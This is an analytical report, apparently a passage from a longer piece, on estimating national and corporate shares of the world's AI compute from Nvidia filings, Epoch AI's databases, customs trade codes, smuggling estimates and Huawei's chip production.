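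Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies don't show that China has more chips than analysts thought, because a Chinese company may buy for a data center in another country, and a Chinese manufacturer may build Nvidia parts into products that it exports. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia (2026) recorded $4.6 billion of revenue from customers headquartered in China. In the same filing, it reported that it had shipped no Hopper data center products to China that quarter and had earned nothing yet from its licenses to sell the H200 there. So probably little of the $4.6 billion came from AI chips installed in China. Gaming GPUs are a likely source, but Nvidia doesn't break the figure down.

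### Taiwan

Reporting revenue by customers' headquarters removed Singapore from the table but made Taiwan look larger. In the October 2025 quarter, customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $13.8 billion, or 24%, of Nvidia's revenue. This could be misread to mean that Taiwan bought almost five times as much as China.

Nvidia corrected this in a footnote, estimating that 86% of its data center revenue from these customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. If the same percentage applied to everything these customers bought, the remaining 14%, for end customers in Taiwan and the rest of the world, would be $1.9 billion, or about 3% of Nvidia's revenue.

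Analysts can't apply that correction unchanged to other quarters. For the full fiscal year to January 2026, Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) puts the American and European share of data center revenue from Taiwanese customers at 76%. If the share was 86% in the October quarter, it must have averaged about 71% over the other three.

The notes on geography in the April and July 2026 filings contain no such estimate. The American share of revenue fell from 78% in the April quarter to 62% in the July quarter, while Taiwan's rose from 15% to 28%, so their combined share fell only from 93% to 90%. Over the same two quarters, revenue from hyperscale customers, most of which are American, rose from $43.1 billion to $48.7 billion, according to Nvidia's breakdown by type of customer, so American demand had not collapsed. The most likely explanation is that American companies ordered more of their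 servers through Taiwanese manufacturers.

Customers with American headquarters paid 69% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026. If all of the "United States and Europe" part of Taiwan's row came from American end customers, the American share would be 84%.

The true figure must be lower because of "sovereign AI", Nvidia's marketing term for projects to build up the AI capacity of a country other than the United States. Governments promote these projects and companies usually own them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of chip owners puts them at 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, or about $29 billion. Nvidia says that customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom drive most of this revenue. But Nvidia's table of revenue by headquarters shows only $4.3 billion for all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China.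 At least about $25 billion of sovereign purchases must therefore be counted under those three, presumably because the buyers went through server makers.

Excluding the sovereign projects and China's row, American end customers account for at most 77% of revenue. Their share could be below 69%, because American server makers also sell to foreign buyers and Nvidia hasn't estimated how much.

These figures are all shares of one company's revenue. About a tenth of that revenue is unrelated to data centers, and the table omits Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's chips. Estimating a country's share of the world's AI compute requires a method that also covers those chips.

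### Dividing the chips among companies

Epoch AI's database of chip owners, launched in April 2026, divides the world total from Epoch AI's sales database among owners. Much of this is simple. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei Ascends to Chinese customers. It also assigns to China the weakened Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market and 10% to 20% of the A100s that Nvidia sold before the 2022 export controls.

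Assigning all H20s to China is known to be slightly wrong, because Nvidia sold about $650 million of them to a customer outside China in the July 2025 quarter. At roughly $12,000 each, that is about 54,000 chips, but H20s are slow enough that these equal only about 8,000 H100-equivalents.

The rest of Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. Epoch AI first uses several kinds of evidence to estimate what fraction of Nvidia's data center revenue comes from each hyperscaler.

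Analysts estimate the largest cloud companies' combined share of Nvidia's chips from Nvidia's own remarks. For most of 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud providers accounted for about 50% of its data center revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which has no cloud business. Including Meta raises the figure to nearly 60%. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia gave a similar figure, slightly above 50%, but this time it meant the top five, including Meta. The share of those five companies had therefore fallen from nearly 60%, although Nvidia's two statements sound the same.

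Bloomberg's analysts attribute 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, more than twice as many as any other hyperscaler. Epoch AI combines these estimates and converts the result into shares of data center revenue, giving Microsoft about 21%.

These estimates mostly describe 2024, so Epoch AI updates them using companies' capital spending. Companies publish their total spending on buildings and equipment but not how much of it went to chips. If Meta had still provided 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have been a shrinking fraction of Meta's capital spending during an AI boom. Epoch AI finds this implausible and raises Meta's share to about 13%. It puts Oracle's share at 7% to 8%, partly because Oracle leases its buildings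 and says the "vast majority" of its spending goes to computing equipment.

Analysts use press reports mainly as a check on their estimates. The Information reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell systems, about 5% of Nvidia's data center revenue for 2025, so it is unlikely that Google or Amazon had largely switched to their own chips. Other reports conflict with estimated chip prices. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Blackwell chips for a data center in Abilene, Texas, but Epoch AI calculates that the chips should cost about $20 billion. Epoch AI suggests that the larger sum may include later expansion or other equipment.

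A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because large customers get discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, their chips per dollar exceed the average by a factor of

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

SemiAnalysis reports discounts of 5% to 10%. With h at about one half, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. For example, Nvidia sold 2.37 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's January data. Microsoft accounted for 21% of the revenue, so its estimated purchases were 2.37 million × 0.21 × 1.04, or about 520,000 H100-equivalents.

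### Companies outside the top five

Epoch AI makes a separate estimate for xAI, a smaller owner and AI developer that is now part of SpaceX. It bases the estimate on the capacity of xAI's two large data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, which held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This method mostly counts chips once they are running, so xAI's total can miss recently delivered ones. Those chips are still in the world total, where they are counted among the chips without an identified owner.

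CoreWeave told investors that it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. The 197,000 GPUs it added drew an average of 1,472 watts each, including the equipment around them. In 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts, so Epoch AI estimated the number of GPUs added by dividing the added power by an estimated wattage for each newer chip. It assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China.

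The estimate was 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation, or 852,000 including chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

The remaining chips go into a category called "Other", which Epoch AI estimates contains roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of the category. Most of this compute may belong to the dozens of neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Many of the sovereign projects belong to neoclouds outside the United States. "Other" also includes Tesla, which said it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025.

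### The results

The five American hyperscalers owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google had the most, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of those came from TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the four largest hyperscalers, and their share had fallen over time. These figures exclude smuggled chips.

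Many of the uncertain steps hardly affect national shares. Epoch AI isn't sure how Nvidia's sales divide between Amazon and Google, and it found only one estimate of Oracle's 2024 purchases, from Omdia. But these companies are all American, so assigning a chip to the wrong one doesn't change the American share. The same will apply to TPUs when Anthropic starts buying its own, as it planned to do in 2026, and the assumption that Google owns every TPU no longer holds. An error changes the American share only if it assigns an American company's chips to a foreign one, or the reverse.

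### From companies to countries

To turn these figures into national shares, an analyst has to assign each company to the country where it is headquartered. This rule is reasonable for ownership, but some cases are awkward. For example, outside investors own part of one of xAI's two data centers, and the rule ignores where those investors come from. Subsidiaries are even harder to assign. When the US government restricted the H20 chip in 2025, it covered companies headquartered in China and companies anywhere with an "ultimate parent" there. An analyst who looks only at a subsidiary's own address would assign the chips of a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary to another country. The resulting shares cover only who owns the chips, which can differ from where they are located, since American hyperscalers also keep chips in data centers abroad.

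The category "Other" is harder to assign. If "over 70%" means 71% for the hyperscalers and China has 5%, "Other" has the remaining 24% of the world's compute. That 24% includes well-known American companies as well as neoclouds in Europe and Asia, so it isn't sensible to treat it all as foreign or to drop it from the calculation. Treating it as foreign gives an American share of 71%. Dropping it gives 71 ÷ 76, or 93%, which assumes that the unidentified chips divide between the United States and China in the same proportion as the identified ones.

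CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla, all American companies, together have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 8% of the world total of about 20 million. Including them brings the American share to about 79%. Nobody has publicly identified the buyers of another 16% or so, about 3.3 million H100-equivalents. This agrees with Epoch AI's remark that "Other" is about a quarter of Nvidia's compute, since Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the world total and a quarter of that is about 16%.

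| Fraction of the unidentified chips that American companies own | American share of the world's AI compute |
| --- | --- |
| None | 79% |
| One third | 84% |
| Two thirds | 90% |
| All | 95% |

The sovereign projects rule out the bottom row. The world added about half of its AI compute in 2025, and Nvidia chips made up about two-thirds of that, or roughly 7 million H100-equivalents. If sovereign projects received 15% of the Nvidia compute, they own about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is 5% of the world's total. The American share can then be no higher than about 90%. This assumes that sovereign customers got as much compute per dollar as everyone else, and that American companies own none of the sovereign projects. Smuggled chips would lower the maximum further. Epoch AI assumes that no smuggled chips came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so they must be subtracted from the unidentified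 chips.

The lower end of the range is more reliable because it counts only companies that are clearly American. Its weakest input is the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales. If hyperscalers bought 50% of Nvidia's compute instead of about 60%, nearly 7% of the world's compute would move into the unidentified group, and the lower end would fall to about 72%.

Such a group can include a very large buyer. In its figures for the fiscal year to January 2026, Nvidia originally counted $105.6 billion, or 55% of data center revenue, as hyperscale revenue. It later moved a single company into the hyperscale category, citing a change in that company's business model, and the revised figures for the year add up to $123.8 billion, or 64%. Nvidia didn't name the company. It may be one that Epoch AI already lists, but if it isn't, this one buyer accounts for a large part of "Other", and its nationality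 alone could move the American share by several percentage points.

Customers outside the hyperscale category are also buying a growing share of Nvidia's output. They accounted for 45% of data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, up from 41% a year earlier, even though Nvidia had moved that company out of the group. Unless analysts can name more of these buyers, the range for the American share will widen as the buyers accumulate chips.

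## Following chips through customs records

Customs records are better evidence of where chips go than company records, because nearly every advanced AI chip crosses at least one border between the factory and the data center, and an importer has to declare it each time. Company records can show who bought a chip, but the buyer may install it anywhere.

The last steps of manufacturing advanced AI chips happen mostly in Taiwan. TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, including Nvidia's Blackwells and AMD's MI300X, according to the Taipei Times (2026). *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article about Epoch AI's research, reports that nearly all of them are also packaged in Taiwan. Few of the chips stay there, so a chip bound for an American data center appears in Taiwan's export records and then in the import records of the United States, or of a country on the way.

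The main chips missing from customs records are those that Chinese companies make and install in China, such as Huawei's Ascends. They don't cross a border, so analysts have to add them from production estimates.

In October 2026, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI launched the AI Chip Imports explorer, a database of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, it combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. It is the source of the estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

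To estimate countries' shares of AI compute from customs records, an analyst has to choose product codes, remove ordinary computers from the totals, follow goods through intermediate countries and convert dollars into compute. The resulting shares are very different from those in the raw records.

### Which product codes catch AI chips

Importers describe their goods with a number from the Harmonized System (HS), a classification that almost all countries share. The first six digits mean the same thing in all of these countries, and each country can add its own digits after them. American import codes have ten digits.

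The US customs code for GPUs, 8542310040, is nearly useless for counting AI chips. In a 2026 note, *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, Federal Reserve Board economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues found that US imports under this code were far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply. They suggest that manufacturers often build GPUs into graphics cards or servers before exporting them. Customs officials then record a server rather than the chips inside it.

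Import figures for chips of every kind leave out those that arrive inside other goods. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (Miller 2025), a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, estimates the value of these missing chips for the United States. The world bought $627 billion of chips in 2024. Miller assumes that the United States used 25% of them, or $156 billion, in line with its share of the world economy. He puts American production at about $68 billion and recorded imports at $40 billion. That leaves around $50 billion of chips that entered the country inside phones, computers, cars and other goods.

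Even the $40 billion includes some chips made in the United States. Companies such as Intel and Texas Instruments send chips they make there to places like Malaysia or Costa Rica for packaging, and the chips count as imports when they come back.

Miller's consumption figure is rough because it is based on the size of the economy. The American share of world demand for AI chips is far above 25%, so the gap between recorded and actual imports is probably wider for these chips. Recorded chip imports are a poor guide to AI compute because factories in countries such as China and Vietnam put many of the chips into products for export. In the 2023 data that Miller uses, China took 32% of the world's chip imports, Hong Kong 19% and the United States 3%, less than Vietnam's share.

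De Soyres and colleagues therefore looked for goods that contain AI chips and settled on three six-digit codes, which cover servers, boards and parts. The table shows what each code covers and how much trade from Taiwan to the United States each government recorded under it in 2024. The amounts are sums of the monthly figures in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026).

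| HS code | What it covers | Example | US record of imports | Taiwan's record of exports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Nvidia DGX server | $15.9 billion | $15.9 billion |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Nvidia HGX baseboard, which holds the AI chips in a server | $6.7 billion | $31.8 billion |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Nvidia GeForce RTX graphics card | $25.0 billion | $6.8 billion |
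| All three | | | $47.6 billion | $54.5 billion |

The two governments' figures for processing units matched almost exactly. Their figures for the other two codes differed greatly, probably because Taiwanese exporters declared boards as "other units" and American importers declared them as parts. By July 2025 the figures for processing units differed too. The United States recorded $8.9 billion that month and Taiwan recorded $3.9 billion. But the totals for all three codes were still close, at $12.9 billion and $13.3 billion.

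An analyst who relies on one code can therefore be wrong by a factor of almost five, depending on whose records they use. Adding the three codes removes most of the discrepancy, but the 2024 totals still differ by about 15%.

In January 2026 the US imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. The items it covers fall under codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, according to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*. These are the same codes de Soyres and colleagues use, which supports their choice. But the tariff may make future data less accurate, because importers now have a reason to declare goods under other codes.

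Simpler proxies are much less reliable. For example, OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 8542.31, which covers processors and controllers, to represent AI chips, and reports $304 billion of world imports in 2023. That is three times Nvidia's Compute revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so most of the $304 billion must be processors for other devices.

In *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026), Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a large language model to pick out the ten-digit US customs codes for products that companies use to build and run AI data centers. By this measure, AI-related goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Only about half of that was computing hardware such as GPUs, processors and memory, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026), and the rest was electrical, networking and cooling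 equipment.

Ten-digit codes allow finer distinctions than six-digit ones, but Waugh's list works only for American trade because other countries use different digits after the sixth. Analysts calculating worldwide shares mostly have to use six-digit codes.

### Ordinary computers in the totals

De Soyres and colleagues found that world imports under their three customs codes totaled $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. They warn that the codes include goods unrelated to AI. Companies that import ordinary servers or gaming graphics cards use the same codes as those that import Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips.

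A crude way to remove these goods is to assume that ordinary trade has stayed at its level in 2022, when spending on AI chips was still small, and to count only the increase since then. The table applies this method to the Federal Reserve's monthly data.

| Importer | Imports, January to June 2025 | Share | Increase over an average half of 2022 | Share of increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
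| United States | $105.6 billion | 39% | $64.8 billion | 49% |
| China and Hong Kong | $70.9 billion | 26% | $37.6 billion | 28% |
| European Union | $21.8 billion | 8% | $7.3 billion | 5% |
| Mexico | $17.3 billion | 6% | $9.2 billion | 7% |
| All others | $56.6 billion | 21% | $14.1 billion | 11% |
| World | $272.2 billion | | $133.1 billion | |

On this assumption, about half of the trade under the three codes was unrelated to the AI boom. The choice of base year doesn't matter much. If ordinary trade is set at its level in the first half of 2023 instead, the United States accounts for 46% of the increase, and China and Hong Kong together account for 29%.

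These shares are still far from Epoch AI's 72% and 10%, partly because China's imports were unusually large in early 2025. They jumped from $8.8 billion in February to $18.7 billion in March, and were back below $10 billion by June. De Soyres and colleagues attribute the surge to buyers stocking up early, and the later fall to geopolitical tensions and restrictions on high-tech exports. Most of the remaining difference probably arises because some goods cross several borders and because dollar value doesn't closely track compute.

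### Goods that cross more than one border

Customs statistics count a chip each time it crosses a border, and many chips cross two or three times on their way to a final user, so trade can exceed sales. Miller puts world chip exports in 2023 at around $800 billion, while chip sales that year were about $526 billion, based on the 2024 total and its 19.1% growth.

Some of this traffic passes through entrepots, which are trading hubs where goods arrive mainly to go somewhere else. Hong Kong was the world's largest recorded exporter of chips in 2023, with $194 billion, or 20% of the total. It also imported $203 billion. The useful quantity for an analyst is what remains:

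retained imports = imports − re-exports

Hong Kong kept about $9 billion worth of the chips it imported, or 4%. An analyst who used gross imports would credit Hong Kong with every chip that arrived, then count most of them again when they reached mainland China.

Subtracting exports from imports works less well for Singapore, which imported $88 billion of chips and exported $104 billion. The result is negative because Singapore has its own chip factories. Analysts can't use customs data alone to separate the chips those factories made or finished from the chips that passed through.

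Mexico poses a different problem because its factories change the product before exporting it. Suppose a Mexican factory imports $30 million of GPU boards from Taiwan, installs them in servers with other parts, and sells the servers to an American cloud company for $45 million. The world's import statistics would then include $75 million of AI hardware, although there is only one set of GPUs. Subtracting Mexico's exports from its imports would leave it with minus $15 million of hardware. The sensible solution is to trace the GPUs and assign all of them to the United States.

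This is a reasonable rule for most of Mexico's trade. In the second quarter of 2025, 82% of Mexico's exports under the three codes went to the United States, according to the Federal Reserve's data. De Soyres and colleagues describe Mexico as largely an assembler for the American market, and a significant part of its imports comes from Taiwan. Removing Mexico's row from the table above as a duplicate would raise the American share of the increase from 49% to 52%.

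Chips can also enter the United States, go to Mexico for assembly and return. Waugh's paper describes Mexico as a key market for both American imports and exports of AI-related goods. US exports of these goods were 35% higher in 2025 than in 2023, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips*. An estimate of American compute therefore has to subtract exports, or it will count some chips twice.

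Since January 2026, a US rule has let the government approve some sales of advanced chips to Chinese customers case by case. The rule covers exports from the United States but not re-exports from other countries, according to the law firm WSGR, and a qualifying lab has to test the chips in the United States first. A Taiwanese-made chip that Nvidia sells to China under this rule is therefore imported into the United States before it is exported to China.

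Miscounting chips in transit could cause large errors. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, waiting for the Chinese government to allow large-scale imports. At the growth rate Li found for rated compute, the world would have added about 12 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026. If the 600,000 chips passed through the United States in those months and an analyst counted them as American, the estimated American share of that added compute would be about five percentage points too high. If the analyst counted Hong Kong as part of China, China's share would include chips that nobody there could yet use.

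The United Nations doesn't list Taiwan under its own name in its trade statistics. It counts Taiwan's trade in a residual category for other parts of Asia, so an analyst who discards residual categories as noise will leave out the main exporter of AI chips.

### From dollars to compute

Customs records mostly give values in dollars. An analyst can convert these to compute in the same way as chip revenue, using a chip's declared value instead of its selling price. But customs forms have no field for the chip model, such as H20 or B300, so the analyst has to estimate which chips are in the shipments. The table shows how much compute $1 billion of imports would contain in four cases. It uses Epoch AI's estimated chip prices and adds 38% for servers, based on one estimate of how much more a complete H100 server costs than its GPUs alone.

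| What arrives | Value per chip | Chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 12,500 |
| Nvidia B300 inside servers | $59,000 | 17,000 | 43,000 |
| Nvidia B300 on its own | $43,000 | 23,000 | 59,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

The TPU has so much compute per dollar because Google pays Broadcom far less per chip than Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia. The TPU row uses Epoch AI's estimate of the price Google pays as the customs value, adding nothing for other parts.

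China's imports lean towards the chips at the top of the table, which provide less compute per dollar, and America's lean towards those at the bottom. Nvidia's main AI chip for China until April 2025 was the H20, and a dollar spent on H20s bought less than a third as much rated compute as a dollar spent on B300 servers. Google, an American company, uses most of its TPUs itself. The dollar shares in the import table therefore understate America's share of compute and overstate China's.

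This effect alone could explain much of the gap between the two sets of figures. Suppose the United States' $64.8 billion share of the $133 billion increase was all B300 servers and China's $37.6 billion share was all H20s. The United States would then have gained nearly six times as much compute as China, though its increase in dollars was less than twice as large. The real mixtures were less extreme, and both countries imported other goods too, but the dollar figures still clearly understate the US gain in compute relative to China's.

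An analyst can narrow down the mix of chips in several ways. Some customs records include quantities or weights, which help tell a $300,000 AI server from a $5,000 ordinary one. Export controls limit what can legally go to China. Estimates of chip sales, such as Epoch AI's, give the mix for the whole world in each quarter. But a customs estimate that uses the mix from a sales estimate will repeat that estimate's errors. If the sales estimate included too many TPUs, for example, the customs estimate would attribute too much compute to the countries that received Google's servers.

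### Epoch AI's results

The explorer gives shares for shorter periods as well as the 72% total. 何 reports that 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026 went to the United States.

Together, the two American figures imply a lower US share in earlier years. If the world's stock grew from 20 million to 32 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026, that half-year accounts for 38% of all compute acquired since 2022. The United States must then have received about 68% of the compute acquired through 2025 for its overall share to be 72%. If the stock grew more slowly in early 2026, the share through 2025 would be closer to 70%.

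Six months is a short period for customs data, though. In the Federal Reserve's series, the American share of raw imports rose from 35% in March 2025 to 49% in July, partly because China's purchases surged and then collapsed. The increase to 78% is large enough to suggest a real shift towards the United States, but some of it may reflect the timing of shipments.

The figure of about 68% for 2025 is also well below the American share by ownership, which was between 79% and 90% at the end of that year. Both estimates can be right, because customs records track where chips are located, regardless of who owns them. If so, American companies keep at least a tenth of the world's AI compute in other countries.

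China's 10% includes chips it makes itself, which an import count would exclude. Huawei's 2025 output alone was between 2% and 3% of the world's stock at the end of that year.

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the compute, so its average chip has about 56% of the rated speed of the world's average chip. The world average includes China's chips, so the gap with other countries is slightly wider. The other 82% of chips provide 90% of the compute, which makes the average chip in China about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

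Epoch AI attributes this gap to China's greater reliance on weaker chips and to export controls. The chips' rated speeds make the gap plausible, since 100,000 Blackwells have as much rated compute as about 790,000 Ascend 910Bs.

Rated speed slightly understates China's share of AI compute. Nvidia weakened the H20 by cutting its arithmetic speed but left it with memory at least as fast as an H100's, so it runs trained models better than its rated speed suggests. China's share of the world's capacity for running trained models is probably somewhat above 10%, though the newest Nvidia chips have much faster memory than the H20.

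All other countries have received the remaining 18% of compute since 2022. The Federal Reserve's import data give a rough idea of how that 18% is divided. The European Union accounted for 5% of the increase in the dollar value of imports in the first half of 2025, and all countries besides the United States, China, Mexico and the EU accounted for 11%. These are shares of trade in servers and parts, so they can't be used as shares of compute.

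### Whether the 10% includes smuggled chips

Epoch AI's summary of the explorer mentions domestic chips but not smuggled ones. Its separate database of chip owners did not include smuggled chips until April 30, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

The size of China's 10% share suggests that it includes many smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total compute. That would put China's total at about 2 million, or 10% of the world's 20 million. Without the smuggled chips, its share would be only 6% or 7%. The match is approximate because the explorer's total runs into 2026, and a customs estimate could also reach 10% by mistaking ordinary servers for AI servers.

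Smuggled chips can appear in customs data because smugglers who break American export rules may still declare the goods when they enter China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst who uses the Chinese figures would count most of these servers without estimating smuggling separately, while one who uses the Malaysian figures would miss them and might leave the chips in Malaysia's total.

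## Estimating China's compute: legal imports, domestic chips and smuggling

Analysts can check the customs estimate of China's compute by building the country's total from its parts:

compute in China = legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimated each part chip by chip.

| Part | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
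| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

Legal imports, domestic chips and smuggled chips together come to 1.82 million H100-equivalents, about 9% of the world's 20 million at the end of 2025. The article's total is 2.8 million because it adds about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad.

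### Legal imports

US export rules determine which chips China can buy legally, and Nvidia has redesigned its products for China each time the rules changed. The table shows ChinaTalk's counts, which draw heavily on Epoch AI's sales data.

| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | Until October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
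| Nvidia H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Various | 35,500 | 22,000 |

Nvidia slowed the chip-to-chip connections on the A800 and H800 but left the chips' arithmetic speed almost unchanged, so they count in full. It cut the H20's arithmetic speed to about 15% of an H200's, so H20s make up 76% of the chips in the table but only 48% of the compute.

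The A100 count is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide, and analysts have to estimate how many went to China. The later Nvidia chips were designed for the Chinese market, so nearly all of their sales were to Chinese buyers.

Legal imports almost stopped in 2025. The United States began requiring licenses for the H20 in April and lifted the restriction in July, but according to Epoch AI, China then restricted H20 imports.

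The rule that took effect in January 2026 allows case-by-case sales of faster chips. According to Forkast, a technology news site, it covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800 and qualifies. A B200 scores about 40,000, which is above the limit.

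Licenses under this rule authorize exports that may not happen, so counting them as imports can overstate China's compute. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), a US House committee released records showing that the US export control agency approved licenses for over 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". If all of these chips were H200s and had arrived, they would have added almost twice as much compute as all of China's earlier legal imports.

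Far fewer H200s seem to have arrived. Roughly 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, and Crawford cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

### Huawei's output

Huawei accounts for over three-quarters of the domestic compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head comes next with about 70,000 H100-equivalents, followed by Cambricon with 44,000. Seven smaller designers have about 90,000 between them.

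Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 have risen over time, from as low as 200,000 to about 800,000. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* gives a range of 200,000 to 300,000, which the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, took from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* mentions a reported target of 400,000. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* used 800,000 as a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI's central estimate is now about 800,000.

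If Huawei had made only 200,000 chips in 2025 with the same mix of models, China would have about 400,000 fewer H100-equivalents. That is 2% of the world's compute, and Chinese companies own just over 5%.

One way to estimate output is to start from the wafers on which manufacturers make the chips:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

A die is one piece of silicon cut from the wafer, and the yield is the fraction of dies that work. Yield falls exponentially as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a 137 mm² phone chip has a yield of 70%, and the same defect density would give an 800 mm² die a yield of 12%.

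By the same arithmetic, the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C would have a yield of about 18%, and the 400 mm² dies in its newer Ascend 950 about 35%. A standard wafer has room for roughly 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. Each chip needs two dies, so one wafer would give about seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. If the yield of the smaller dies were 50%, one wafer would give 36 Ascend 950s. Analysts have to guess the yields at SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, so an estimate based on wafers alone has a wide range.

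Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei relies more on memory. High-bandwidth memory is the scarcest input for Huawei, and US controls have restricted its export to China since December 2024. The study estimates how many chips Huawei's remaining foreign memory could support in 2026:

1. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million memory stacks of 16 gigabytes each before the controls. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes.
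2. Huawei's late-2024 and 2025 production used about 122 million gigabytes. That covers 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes, and assumes that 80% of chips survive packaging.
3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would survive packaging.
4. Epoch AI assumes that memory smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips. This saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, which makes 430,000.

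The table adds the other types of memory. The compute column uses the chips' rated speeds.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 348,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
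| Total | | 1,500,000 | 888,000 |

Epoch AI puts Huawei's total at 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia. Using the ends of Epoch AI's intervals most favorable to Huawei raises this to 6%. CFR also arrived at 4% for 2026, though it assumed Huawei would make 2 million chips.

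Some of the inputs are weak. Epoch AI infers the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and calls the result highly speculative. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. This matches Epoch AI's total, but the two figures are not fully independent, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from Huawei's reported plans.

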